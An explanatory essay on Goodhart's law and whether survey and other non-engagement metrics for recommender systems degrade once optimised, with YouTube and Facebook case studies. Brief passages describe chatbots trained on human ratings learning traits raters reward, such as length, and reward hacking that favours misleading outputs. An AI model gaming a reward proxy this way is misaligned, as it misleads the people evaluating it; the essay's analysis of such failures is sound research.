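# Whether replacements for engagement metrics fail once they are optimised

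## What are the alternatives to engagement, and why might they fail too?

A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, videos, articles or products each user sees, and in what order. Those run by Facebook, YouTube, Instagram and LinkedIn rank mainly by engagement, the recorded actions people take on an item, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and watch time. Critics have argued for years that these actions are a poor guide to what people value, and platforms have begun to mix in other measures, such as survey answers. But a survey answer is also a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something that can't be measured directly, and proxies have often become less accurate once people tried to raise them.

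### How ranking works

When someone opens an app, the system collects a pool of candidate items and predicts, for each one, how likely this particular user is to click, comment or share, and how long they will watch. It multiplies every prediction by a weight, adds the results and sorts the pool by the total. The formula is the value function:

score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

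*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop of 18 people, most of them from seven large platforms. It describes a weighted sum like this as the core of a typical ranking system, often with hundreds of further terms and adjustments.

The weights matter as much as the predictions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system gives post A a 30% chance of a click and a 1% chance of a comment, and post B 10% and 4%. If a click counts 1 and a comment counts 10, B ranks first, with 0.50 to A's 0.40. If a comment counts only 2, A ranks first, with 0.32 to B's 0.18, although the posts and the user are the same. "Replacing" engagement usually means adding one more term to this sum, such as the predicted chance that the user would call the post worth their time, and giving it enough weight to change the order.

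Explicit ratings came before engagement metrics. *Beyond Engagement*, a 2021 post by Jonathan Stray for the non-profit Partnership on AI, traces the history. In the mid-1990s GroupLens, a filter for the Usenet discussion forums, asked readers to rate posts with a single keystroke, and Netflix later relied on star ratings. Too few people rated what they read or watched, so designers turned to clicks and purchases, which they could record without asking users for ratings.

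Platforms have stayed with engagement because it keeps people coming back, which the industry calls retention. Facebook and Instagram ran experiments in 2020 that gave some users a roughly chronological feed, and over three months those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. On Twitter, a group that stayed on a chronological feed from 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day. These tests overstate the effect of the engagement terms alone, because they compare a chronological feed with the full production ranking, which contains much besides predicted engagement, but no company would ignore gaps of that size.

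Critics of engagement metrics argue that users can keep returning to a platform without benefiting from it. Stray and Hadfield (2023), in *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement*, cite clickbait as proof that a click does not mean an item is good, and report that many critics want platforms to aim for long-term value to users. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) treats widespread regret, or reports of lost self-control, as a sign that a design is failing its users. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) make a theoretical version of the argument in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*. Their model has popular items that everyone likes moderately and niche items that a few people love and the rest dislike. If the fans are few enough, the policy that maximises engagement never shows a niche item, so the platform never learns who the fans are. For a platform that gives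 the future a good deal of weight, a policy that starts with one item of each kind and adapts to the user's choices lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises users' benefit by 53%. The 53% is not an estimate for a real feed, because the model assumes that the fewer fans a niche item has, the more they enjoy it. But the model does show how a platform could lose a lot of value for its users without seeing anything unusual in its engagement figures.

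### The measures on offer

An item-level survey asks users about a single item. For example, Facebook and Instagram have both asked "Is this post worth your time?" Platforms ask the question on a small random sample of views, which is appealing partly because a minority of heavy users produces most of the clicks, and the sample need not lean towards them. Almost none of the items the system has to rank have an answer, so engineers train a survey model to predict how a given user would have answered. Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop said they already used such surveys.

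User-level surveys ask people about their whole experience of a platform. In 2023 YouTube asked people, "Which of the following have you experienced on your YouTube homepage today?", with options such as too many "clickbait" videos and too few from new topics. The answers describe a day or a session, so a ranking system cannot tell from them which video to move up. Platforms use these surveys mostly to judge changes to the product.

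Star and thumbs ratings fall between surveys and engagement. Cunningham and colleagues list "What star rating would you give this item?" among their item-level questions, yet they count upvotes and downvotes as engagement. The useful distinction is who initiates the rating, because someone who wants to change a score can press a thumbs-up button at any time but cannot choose to be in a random sample.

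Bridging agreement is approval from people who usually disagree, taken as a sign of quality, and measuring it doesn't require asking users a separate question. Twitter's Birdwatch, since renamed Community Notes, favours a correction to a post when users who usually disagree both find it helpful. Similarly, an internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments which drew a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality than those which drew a uniform one.

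Well-being scales measure how a person's life is going and may not mention an app at all. The OECD's Better Life Index, which compares living conditions across countries, includes crime rates and a survey question on whether people feel safe walking alone at night. Partnership on AI noted that the technical standard IEEE 7010 already included hundreds of such measures for possible use with AI systems, but doubted that they would be specific enough for many of those systems.

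### Where a target can sit

The claim that a platform "maximises" something can mean four things, which Cunningham and colleagues separate.

| Level | What happens there | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | A company or large team tries to raise a total | Daily active users, revenue, share of views going to rule-breaking posts |
| Team goal | A team has 6 to 12 months to beat a holdback group, users who stay on the old system | Change in daily active users, views or quality |
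| Launch test | Engineers try a feature on some users for one or two weeks, then decide whether to release it | Change in clicks, views or quality |
| Term in the value function | The system adds a prediction to each item's score | Predicted click, predicted quality |

These levels differ in optimisation pressure, meaning how hard a system or person searches for whatever scores highest. In the value function, the system compares every candidate for every user on every visit, so any type of item that the prediction overrates will rise. In a launch test, engineers choose among only a handful of variants, but because the test is short, it lets through changes that help at first and do harm later. At the upper two levels, people make few comparisons, but they can use methods that no formula includes, and their reviews or pay may depend on the result. This ordering is an inference from the number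 of alternatives compared, and no one seems to have measured the pressure at each level.

There is evidence that the length of the measurement period matters. Facebook kept a random group of users on a ranking formula that left out some quality terms, chiefly those against clickbait and pages full of adverts. After one month these users were more active than everyone else, with about 0.4% more views, but after two years they were less active. Removing the quality terms would therefore have looked like an improvement in a short launch test.

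Ranking changes also typically move broad measures such as well-being or political polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, too little for an ordinary two-week test to detect. The measures closest to what people care about therefore tend to end up at the top of the table, where the search is weakest, and predicted survey answers go into the value function, where it is strongest. A platform can keep a measure off all four levels, and staff can watch it as a check on the rest without ever optimising it. The outside surveys of regret that the Knight-Georgetown Institute recommends would be one such held-out measure.

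### Goodhart's law

The general worry that a measure will fail once it is optimised is known as Goodhart's law, and it comes from central banking. In the early 1970s central banks began to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply. Of the several ways to measure money, each country tended to choose the one that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures that governments had chosen as targets. Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, remarked at a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers in 1976, identifies his "Problems of Monetary Management" as the first reference to the law.

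In his own account, reposted on a central banking blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls the law a throwaway line based on limited observation. He gives two reasons why it might hold. People governed by a target have an incentive to change their behaviour to meet it. The authorities who set the target like to show success, so they may change their own conduct or ignore it when others manipulate the figure.

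The version of Goodhart's law most people know is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern put it that way in *‘Improving ratings’*, her 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities. Her wording allows no exceptions, whereas Goodhart described a tendency. *goodhart as epistemologist*, an essay in the Back of Mind newsletter, objects to replacing "statistical regularity" with "measure", and to readers concluding that targets always mislead. If the popular wording were literally true, there would be no point in asking which replacement for engagement holds up best. Goodhart's wording leaves that question open, and evidence can settle it.

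Advocates of new metrics have raised this problem themselves. Partnership on AI warned in the same 2021 post that even well-chosen metrics suffer from it, because using a metric as a goal "changes its meaning", but still called metrics indispensable for large platforms. The post also proposed paying users to answer questions regularly, so that a learning system could work out "what will make the user answer the survey question more positively". This would make survey answers a goal too, exposing them to the same problem.

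Five kinds of optimiser can apply that pressure. A ranking model does it without any intent, because sorting by its predictions moves the items it overestimates up the ranking. Content makers study what the ranking rewards and produce more of it. Facebook found in 2019 that many of the most popular pages and groups for American identities, such as African Americans or Christians, had administrators in Kosovo and Macedonia who mainly reposted copied material with high engagement. Organised raters coordinate their votes, reports or blocks to push other people's posts up or down. Employees have goals to meet, and they also write the survey questions. Participants at the 2024 workshop observed that a company can try out wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial change to the ranking. Finally, developers train AI models, especially chatbots, on human ratings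 of their replies, and training reinforces any trait that raters reward, whether or not it helps them. Gaming occurs when any of these optimisers raises the score without raising what it is meant to measure.

### Two distinctions

A measure can be poor from the start, or it can get worse because somebody optimised it. Clicks had both problems. They were always a weak sign of value, because people often click to find out whether they want something. They became a worse one when headline writers, rewarded for clicks, learned to attract them even when the article would disappoint the reader. A measure that was poor from the start needs a better question or a better sample, and easing the pressure on it achieves little. One that got worse under optimisation may need less weight, regular renewal or protection against manipulation. To tell which problem a measure has, an investigator has to compare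 how well it tracked what people value before and after it became a target.

*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models a clear-cut form of decay. A prediction formula learns from honest data, and people later alter the inputs, at some cost to themselves, because the formula now decides something they care about. Real cases are less clear-cut, including the one that gave rise to Goodhart's law. Central banks picked the measure of the money supply with the steadiest record, and the best record among several usually owes something to luck. Some of the later breakdown could therefore have happened even if no one had changed their behaviour. Goodhart acknowledged that the oil shock of 1973–74 also disturbed the figures.

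The other distinction is whether optimising a proxy brings less gain than its backers promised or leaves people worse off than before. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, make nearly the same distinction. Under their weak Goodhart's law, pushing the measure further is useless for the true goal, and under the strong one it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a benign case, where the measure gradually becomes less able to tell good from better among the top scorers while the goal keeps rising. Strathern's sentence would be true in that case, but optimising would still be worth doing. Which case applies depends on how extreme the measure's errors can get and how they relate to the goal.

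Any harm a new measure does in a feed should also be judged against the engagement ranking it replaced, since nobody has a perfect ranking to compare it with. A survey score that tracks what people value only half as well as it once did may still be a better guide than clicks.

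## How does optimisation spoil a measure that was good when it was chosen?

Goodhart's remark describes a statistical relationship collapsing under pressure but does not explain why it collapses. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four causes: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. A ranking system can produce regressional and extremal failures just by picking the items with the highest scores. Causal and adversarial failures require somebody to act on the items, the users or the survey.

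### Four causes of failure

Choosing the items that score highest on a proxy favours those whose scores are too high, as well as those that are valuable. If a platform ranks videos by the predicted chance that a user will call them worth their time, the top video is probably good, but its predicted score is probably too high. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional failure and regard it as unavoidable because no proxy is exact.

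Extremal failure occurs when the top scores come from cases unlike the ones on which engineers checked the measure. A survey model might learn, correctly, that people value posts from accounts they visit often. But an account that a user visits forty times a day may belong to an ex-partner whose posts the user doesn't value. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed to measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional failure to interpolation, which means estimating between known points, and extremal failure to extrapolation, which means estimating beyond them. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate, because the relationship between the measure and the goal can change sharply as optimisation increases.

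In causal failure, someone raises a score by changing something that doesn't affect what the score is meant to measure. People probably give kinder answers after a session than when interrupted during one, so a product team could raise the average by moving the question to the end, without improving the recommendations. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a less obvious case from chatbot training. Informative answers tend to be long, so a model that predicts ratings may learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Selecting for high predicted ratings then yields longer answers that are no better.

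Adversarial failure involves another party with its own aims. Someone who wants to sell a diet supplement can work out which videos the survey model overrates, such as tearful recovery stories, and put the supplement into those. Manheim and Garrabrant show that a check on the whole pool could miss this, because the seller's aims and a high score may be unrelated across all videos but related among the top scorers, which are the ones people see. An incentive can also turn a neutral party into an adversary. In a story that may not be true, British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. A platform that pays creators according to their survey scores risks turning them into adversaries in the same way.

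The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful, and that regressional error does not seem to be what Goodhart was talking about. The second objection is fair, because in the regressional case the measure has not deteriorated. Its errors were there when engineers adopted it, and optimisation has only begun to select for them. Extremal failure is similar, because the measure was always wrong about unusual cases, but they were too rare for anyone to notice. Only causal and adversarial failures change the relationship between a measure and the thing it measures. Regressional error still needs careful handling, because it can look the same as a measure getting worse.

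### What selection alone does

Suppose that the true values of items follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that

proxy = value + error,

where the error is independent of the value and has the same distribution. Half of the variation in scores then comes from value, so an item's expected value is half its score. The table gives the average result when a system picks the top scorer from pools of different sizes.

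| Items in the pool | Proxy score of the top scorer | Its true value | Overstatement | Value of the best item in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

The value of the chosen item doubles between the smallest pool and the largest, and at every size it is about 71% of the best value available. The amount by which the score overstates that value also doubles, so an analyst who compared scores with outcomes might wrongly conclude that the measure was failing.

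Halving every score would remove the overstatement but leave the order unchanged, so the same item would be chosen. A correction changes the order only if some scores contain more error than others. In star ratings, for example, an average of three votes is much noisier than an average of 500. If a thinly rated item has an error variance of 4, its expected value is a fifth of its score, so a score of 3 implies a value of 0.6. If a heavily rated item has an error variance of 0.25, its expected value is four-fifths of its score, so a score of 1.5 implies a value of 1.2, and it should rank above the item that scored 3.

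Majka and El-Mhamdi give a more general formula, which also covers errors that depend on value. For items that score above a high threshold m,

expected value ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of value, b the variance of the error and c the covariance between them. With a and b equal to 1 and c equal to 0, the fraction is one half, as before. The numerator, a + c, is also the covariance between value and proxy. So if value and error are jointly normal, and the proxy had a positive correlation with value to begin with, selecting harder never makes value fall. This is the benign case of Goodhart's law. In the example the correlation is 0.71 across all items and about 0.30 within the top 1%, simply because the top scorers have similar scores and what still separates them is mostly error.

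### When errors have heavy tails

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. A heavy-tailed distribution, such as the power laws found in word frequencies, social networks and book sales, regularly produces a few that are many times the usual size. El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse a case in which true value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and the errors follow a power law. The errors are mostly small, with a standard deviation 1/256 of that of value, so proxy and value correlate almost perfectly. As selection becomes stricter, the average value of the selected items rises at first, then falls sharply and ends up at 0.5, the average for items picked at random. Because value never exceeds 1, a proxy score of 5 must come mainly from a very large error, and a bad item is about as likely to have one as a good item.

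They derive a rough limit on how selective to be from such cases. If the correlation between proxy and value is ρ, selecting a smaller share of items than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. That share is about 48% for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99. A feed that shows the top ten of a thousand candidates selects 1%, which would need a correlation of 0.99995, and predictions of human answers are unlikely to get near that.

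However, the limit describes bad cases, and normally distributed errors impose no comparable limit. When value also has a heavy tail, so that a few items are worth vastly more than the rest, the result depends on which tail is heavier. If value has the heavier tail, the proxy remains excellent at the very top. If the errors do, value can still fall, but perhaps only under much stronger selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, the fall began at around the top 1 in 4 million items, compared with about 1 in 256 when value was bounded.

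Predicted survey answers cannot contain power-law errors, because a probability never exceeds 1, but bounded scores can still mislead among the highest-scoring outputs. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible chatbot replies. Two are common, each appearing 49% of the time, with true acceptability of 0.9 and 0.6 and proxy scores of 0.62 and 0.48. The third appears 2% of the time and has an acceptability of 0.4, but its proxy score is 0.64 because it is full of a misleading feature that the proxy partly counts as quality. Proxy and acceptability have a correlation of about 0.88 over replies as they normally occur, yet a system that always picks the top scorer picks the rare reply, the worst of the three. Developers who train AI models on human approval face the same problem, since strong optimisation favours outputs that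 were scarce in the evaluator's training data, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

If a measure's errors are unrelated to value, selecting by it cannot do worse on average than picking at random, because higher value always makes a high score more likely. Selection can do worse than random only if the errors depend on value and are largest where value is low. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct such a case, in which value falls towards its minimum as the score rises, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct one in which value falls without limit. Errors like these are plausible, because someone with an empty video has more reason than most to give it a misleading title.

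### When the ranking changes the user

A feed can also make its errors worse by changing the people whose feedback it relies on. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate this with one user and a stream of items, each represented by a number. The user has an inborn preference for 0.2, and their current preference is a weighted average of that and everything they have seen so far. After each item, they ask for a larger or smaller number, and the algorithm moves in that direction by a step that shrinks over time. The closer an item is to the user's current preference, the more satisfied they are. The designer chooses only the size of the first step.

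The designer tests step sizes on a model that has the user's taste right but overstates how firmly the user holds it. The inborn taste weighs as much as 50 items of past consumption in the model, but only 5 in the real user. El-Mhamdi and Hoang tried 100,000 random step sizes and found a correlation of 0.8 between the satisfaction the test predicted and what the real user would get over 100 rounds. Yet the step size that scored best in the test, 0.19, gave the real user a total satisfaction of 986, while a step size of 0.31 would have given 56,539.

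They do not regard this as compelling evidence about real systems, and their formula for satisfaction exaggerates the effect. It gives 100,000 for an exact match and about 100 for a miss of 0.1. The best total over 100 rounds is therefore less than the satisfaction from a single exact match, so a slight change in the step can add or remove nearly all of it. The simulation also leaves out a common worry about feeds, that people come to want things that are bad for them, because it counts an acquired wish as fully as the original one.

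Even so, it shows why a feedback loop makes reversal possible. A test on stored data assumes that what the algorithm shows users doesn't change them. In use, each item affects the user's next response, which affects the next item, so a small mistake about how easily the user is influenced can grow with every round instead of averaging out. The mistake also tends to be largest for the algorithms that change users most, so the test is least reliable for them. Surveys offer only partial protection, because someone who has watched one kind of video for a year may honestly say they want more of it.

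### When content makers respond

Content makers adapt to a ranking as well, and they do it on purpose. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model this as a contest. Two or more creators each make one item, and each decides how much quality to put into it and how many gaming tricks, such as clickbait or provocation. Quality and tricks both raise engagement, but tricks are the cheaper way to do it. Users like quality, dislike tricks and skip any item that would leave them worse off than doing something else. In the version that stands for a feed counting retweets,

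engagement = quality + gaming

user's benefit = quality − gaming / t + α

creator's cost = quality + γ × gaming.

Here t is the user's tolerance for tricks, α is the benefit of an item made with no effort, and γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) is the effort that gaming takes relative to quality. The platform shows the most engaging item the user would accept, and that item's creator earns 1.

At equilibrium, when no creator can gain by changing course, items with more gaming tricks have at least as much quality as items with fewer, and usually more. A creator who adds tricks has to add enough quality to keep the user from leaving, but has no reason to add more. With t and α both equal to 1, an item with 1.5 units of gaming needs 0.5 units of quality, and an item with 2 units of gaming needs 1. In both cases the user's benefit is zero. Quality and manipulation could therefore rise together in a feed while its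 users gained nothing.

Immorlica and colleagues prove that gaming and quality rise together on platforms where gaming takes effort and all users have the same tolerance for it. If tolerance varies, the two still rise together among items aimed at one type of user, but not necessarily across the whole platform. The result also requires that users can judge an item before consuming it and decline it. If they couldn't, creators in the model would have no reason to invest in quality, since tricks raise engagement with less effort.

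Making gaming harder can lower quality in this model. No creator puts in more effort than the prize of 1 justifies. With t and α still equal to 1, a creator who can game without effort puts all their effort into quality, and the most elaborate item has 1 unit of quality and 2 of gaming. If gaming takes half as much effort as quality, the most elaborate item has a third of a unit of quality and one and a third of gaming. Immorlica and colleagues show that when users are all alike, average quality falls as gaming takes more effort. They suggest that platforms might improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, so that creators need not spend effort working them out. That advice is hard to reconcile with their result on welfare. When gaming takes no effort, competition drives the user's benefit to zero, whereas random recommendations would leave creators with no reason to make any effort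 and still give the user α. With two types of user, engagement ranking does better than random recommendations in some cases and worse in others.

Immorlica and colleagues' empirical check is weak. They use a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, who judged how angry each tweet's author seemed, and treat anger as a proxy for gaming and the number of likes as a proxy for quality. The correlation between anger and likes was 0.13 in the algorithmic feed and 0.09 in the chronological one, and for non-political tweets in the chronological feed it was indistinguishable from zero. Likes are themselves a form of engagement, so a positive correlation may show only that anger attracts likes.

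The alternative favoured in the model is to rank by quality directly, which Immorlica and colleagues think a platform could approximate by asking users for occasional feedback. Ranking by quality does better partly because the model assumes that no trick can raise quality. Survey answers are easier to manipulate. If creators find an easy way to earn good answers, for instance by telling viewers how much they have just learned, a survey-based ranking gives them much the same incentives as an engagement-based one.

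New entrants can make a measure less useful even if nobody already on the platform changes. *After One-Click Video* (2026) looks at platforms that try out each new video on a small audience and promote the ones that do well. Some producers design the cover and the first three seconds for that trial. In the paper's toy model, if the supply of new videos triples and all the additions are mass-produced videos that just pass the trial, good videos make up only about 7% of the top pool. The 7% assumes that every addition passes, but the model shows how an unchanged test can lose its value when the mix of videos entering it changes.

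### How to tell whether a measure has decayed

The before-and-after comparison needs a held-out measure to stand in for value. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a paper on training AI models for legal reasoning, makes this comparison continuously by computing the correlation between the proxy and the true score over a moving window. A correlation near 1 is healthy, and a drift towards 0 or below suggests that the model is gaming the proxy. On a feed, the same calculation could compare predicted survey answers with a later measure, such as reports of regret some days afterwards.

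A fall in correlation can mislead, though. In the example with normal errors, the correlation was far lower within the top 1% than across all items, although the measure had not got worse. An analyst who measured the correlation across a broad sample before launch and across only promoted items afterwards would therefore see a large drop even if the measure were as good as before. Both measurements have to come from the same kind of sample, ideally a random one that includes items the new ranking would place low.

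*Better Call Reward* also measures how much of the proxy's gain is unmatched by the true score, without using correlations within a window. It sets an exchange rate between the two from the first tenth of training. Suppose the proxy rose by 2 points for every point of the true score in that phase. If the proxy later gains 6 points while the true score gains 1, the true gain accounts for only 2 of the 6, and the remaining 4 are a warning. The method assumes that the proxy was sound early on, so it can detect decay but not a measure that was poor from the start. A platform also has no true score, only a held-out measure.

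Fresh surveys on items that the new ranking promotes are the best check for extremal failure, because the survey model had the least data on those items. Staff can group promoted items by predicted answer and compare each group's prediction with what users now say. If the predictions hold for middling items but fail at the top, the ranking has probably moved beyond the range where the model works. Staff can then look for the cause by repeating the questions on a stored set of old items. If predictions still hold for old items but fail for new ones, makers have probably changed what they produce, and if they fail for both, users have probably changed. The Twitter survey that Immorlica and colleagues used has part of this design, since it covered the top ten tweets in both the algorithmic and the chronological feeds. Fresh surveys cannot detect tricks that work on the survey question itself,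 because these inflate predicted and actual answers alike, so detecting them requires a different, held-out measure.

Holdback groups can detect slow changes in users, as Facebook's two-year comparison did when it reversed the result of the first month. They are much worse at detecting changes in content, because the holdback group and other users see posts from the same pool. Once creators adapt to the new ranking, the holdback group sees the altered posts too, so the comparison understates the damage. To measure the creators' response, a platform would have to introduce the ranking in one country or language well before another that shares few creators with it.

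## What happened when platforms replaced their main metric before?

YouTube changed the main measure behind its recommendations from clicks to watch time in 2012, and Facebook changed its main measure to "meaningful social interactions" in 2018. Both companies presented the change as a gain for users. Both new measures were still forms of engagement, so neither case directly tests a survey or bridging measure. Together, though, the two cases cover everything from the reasons for adopting a replacement metric to the later corrections.

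### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

When the engineer Cristos Goodrow took over YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, his team cared most about views. It set a machine-learning system to maximise clicks, and views surged. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015), based on an interview with Goodrow, reports that when the team studied how people used the site, it found many hopping quickly from one video to the next. Someone looking for footage of a recent fight might click on a picture of a punch and get a man in his living room talking about the fight. The system counted each click as a success, so a user who needed five attempts to find the footage added five times as many views as one who found it immediately.

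Makers of misleading videos had learned to attract clicks, as headline writers had, and the learning system then recommended whichever videos got the most clicks. The evidence for this is Goodrow's recollection, and he was explaining a decision he had helped to make.

On 15 March 2012 YouTube made watch time the deciding factor in its recommendations. Daily views immediately fell by about 20%. Some creators rang to ask whether YouTube was broken, and one who had quit his job to make misleading videos complained that he would have to go back to work. According to Goodrow, as many people visited the site as before, and total watch time rose significantly.

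YouTube explained its reasoning in a post to creators later that year. The system now favoured videos that increased viewers' total time on the site, including time spent on whatever they watched afterwards. The company inferred that people who watched more were happier with what they had found, and added that longer viewing would bring in more revenue.

The reported long-run benefits are less certain than the fall in views. Cunningham and colleagues cite the switch as a case where clicks fell in the short term and retention rose in the long term. Their source, YouTube's 2021 post about its recommendation system, gives the 20% fall but no retention figure, and in Goodrow's 2015 account, visits held steady. Watch time did grow. Business Insider reported growth of 50% a year after the switch, and Tubefilter (2017) reported a tenfold rise since 2012, to a billion hours a day. But the Wall Street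 Journal, which first reported the tenfold rise, credited it to the use of artificial intelligence to personalise suggestions, so it isn't clear evidence of the new metric's effect. Watch time was also the new target, so a rise in it cannot show that the target was a good one.

Creators began to adapt within months. Some made shorter videos, hoping that more viewers would finish them, and others made longer ones, hoping to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups that this might backfire, because the system was optimising the whole viewing session. But in the same post it promised creators as much data on watch time as they already had on views, which would make it easier to optimise for watch time.

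Watch time also had a weakness that creators didn't cause and that already existed in 2012. In an interview that AI Podcast Clips' *YouTube Algorithm Basics* reproduces, Goodrow recalls flicking through television channels late at night and ending up watching *Under Siege 2*. If someone had asked him the next day, he would have said he wished he had gone to bed. He had spent two hours on something he didn't value, and watch time would count them the same as two hours spent on a film he loved.

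In 2015 YouTube noticed sensational tabloid videos appearing on users' homepages and began to demote them. By 2019 critics were concerned about toxic videos and videos popular with small, very active communities that held extreme views. Fortune (2019) reported that the company was working on a new metric, "quality watch time", which might make such videos less prominent. How far watch time was to blame is disputed. Academic studies of whether YouTube's recommendations led people towards extreme material have had conflicting results, and YouTube said in 2021 that it had no evidence that "borderline" videos (those that come close to breaking its rules) were more engaging on average than others.

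The demotion of tabloid videos supports YouTube on one point. Watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks but higher than a holdback group's after three months, so tabloid videos were not good for watch time in the long run. At least part of the fault therefore lay in predicting how long people would watch a video immediately, when the company wanted to increase viewing over months. As with Facebook's quality terms, a short launch test would have given the wrong answer.

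YouTube made two kinds of correction. It asked viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, counted only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime", and trained a model on the ratings. It also hired people to assess news, science and other informational videos, and let their judgements override the other signals, because a viewer may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. From 2019 it demoted borderline videos, and reported that Americans spent 70% less time watching such videos when they were recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. That figure covers only the videos that YouTube's own classifiers identified as borderline.

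Watch time seems to have been imperfect from the start but still better than clicks, which it replaced. Goodrow described the link between time and value as real but loose. Creators tried to game watch time, but YouTube has not published a before-and-after comparison of minutes with viewers' ratings, which would show whether this made an extra minute a weaker sign of value. On the available evidence, watch time brought less improvement than YouTube's 2012 post implied, but little evidence suggests that it left viewers worse off than clicks had.

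### Why Facebook adopted "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that product managers would aim to help people interact more with friends and family, rather than find relevant content. He cited research suggesting that passive consumption, especially of video, was worse for well-being than interacting with other people, and said he expected time spent on Facebook to fall.

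*Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) explained how Facebook would rank posts in the News Feed, its main stream of posts. Facebook would predict which posts a user might want to discuss with friends and move those up. Posts from friends and family would take priority over those from publishers and businesses, which should expect to reach fewer people, though a news article that prompted a lot of discussion could still do well. Facebook would also continue to push down engagement bait, meaning posts that goaded people into commenting.

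Staff also had a commercial reason, which became public in 2021 after Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed thousands of internal documents. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017. Original posts, in which people write about their own lives, had been falling for years, and staff feared that users might eventually stop using Facebook. The two motives did not have to conflict, and an employee argued in an internal training video that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them. But the commercial motive favoured a formula built on the actions that were in decline.

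### The formula

The team had little more than a month to design the measure, which staff called MSI. Metz reported for CNN Business, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, that an internal note from December 2017 gives these weights for the first half of 2018.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
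| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it contained at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. A message or reshare also qualified if it included a photo or video. Facebook could then multiply the points by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Hagey and Horwitz report the same weights except for invitations, where they give 5 points for a reply and 30 for a significant reply.

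These weights don't depend on a comment's content. In an invented example, a wedding photo with 40 likes and 2 five-word comments from close friends, whose interactions count in full, earns 40 + 60 = 100 points. A political article with 10 likes and 12 comments from strangers insulting one another earns (10 + 360) × 0.3 = 111 points, so it scores higher than the photo even after the 70% discount for strangers.

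The team had surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Who an interaction was with mattered more to people than what kind it was. Many put little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as a matter between the sharer and the sharer's friends. Yet a reshare with a few words added still earned 30 points. Jenna Burrell, then research director at the non-profit Data & Society, objected that the note does not mention asking people about the posts themselves. This seems the most serious flaw in the design, because Facebook used answers about how it feels to give or receive a comment to decide which posts other people should see.

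Facebook also based the weights on experiments in which it gave some posts slightly more likes or comments and used the results to predict how many more original posts their authors would write. To that extent, the points measured what kept people posting rather than what benefited them. Some of the design predated the 2018 announcement. According to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, Facebook had counted every reaction emoji, including the angry face, as five likes since 2017.

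Facebook used meaningful social interactions (MSI) simultaneously as a goal for teams, a measure of success in experiments and, through predicted comments and reshares, a set of terms in the value function. One of those terms, "downstream MSI", ranked a post higher if the system predicted that people would comment on it or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares. The viewer might be several steps away from anyone who knew the original author, even though MSI was meant to promote interaction with friends and family.

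### What the change did

The change at first succeeded by the company's own measures. Tests in August 2018 found that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but an internal note quoted by Metz lists time spent looking at the News Feed among the measures that rose during 2018. Both could be true if people watched less video elsewhere in the app. But in April 2018 the company found that MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by the end of September it was using a mixture of MSI and recommended video in 11 countries.

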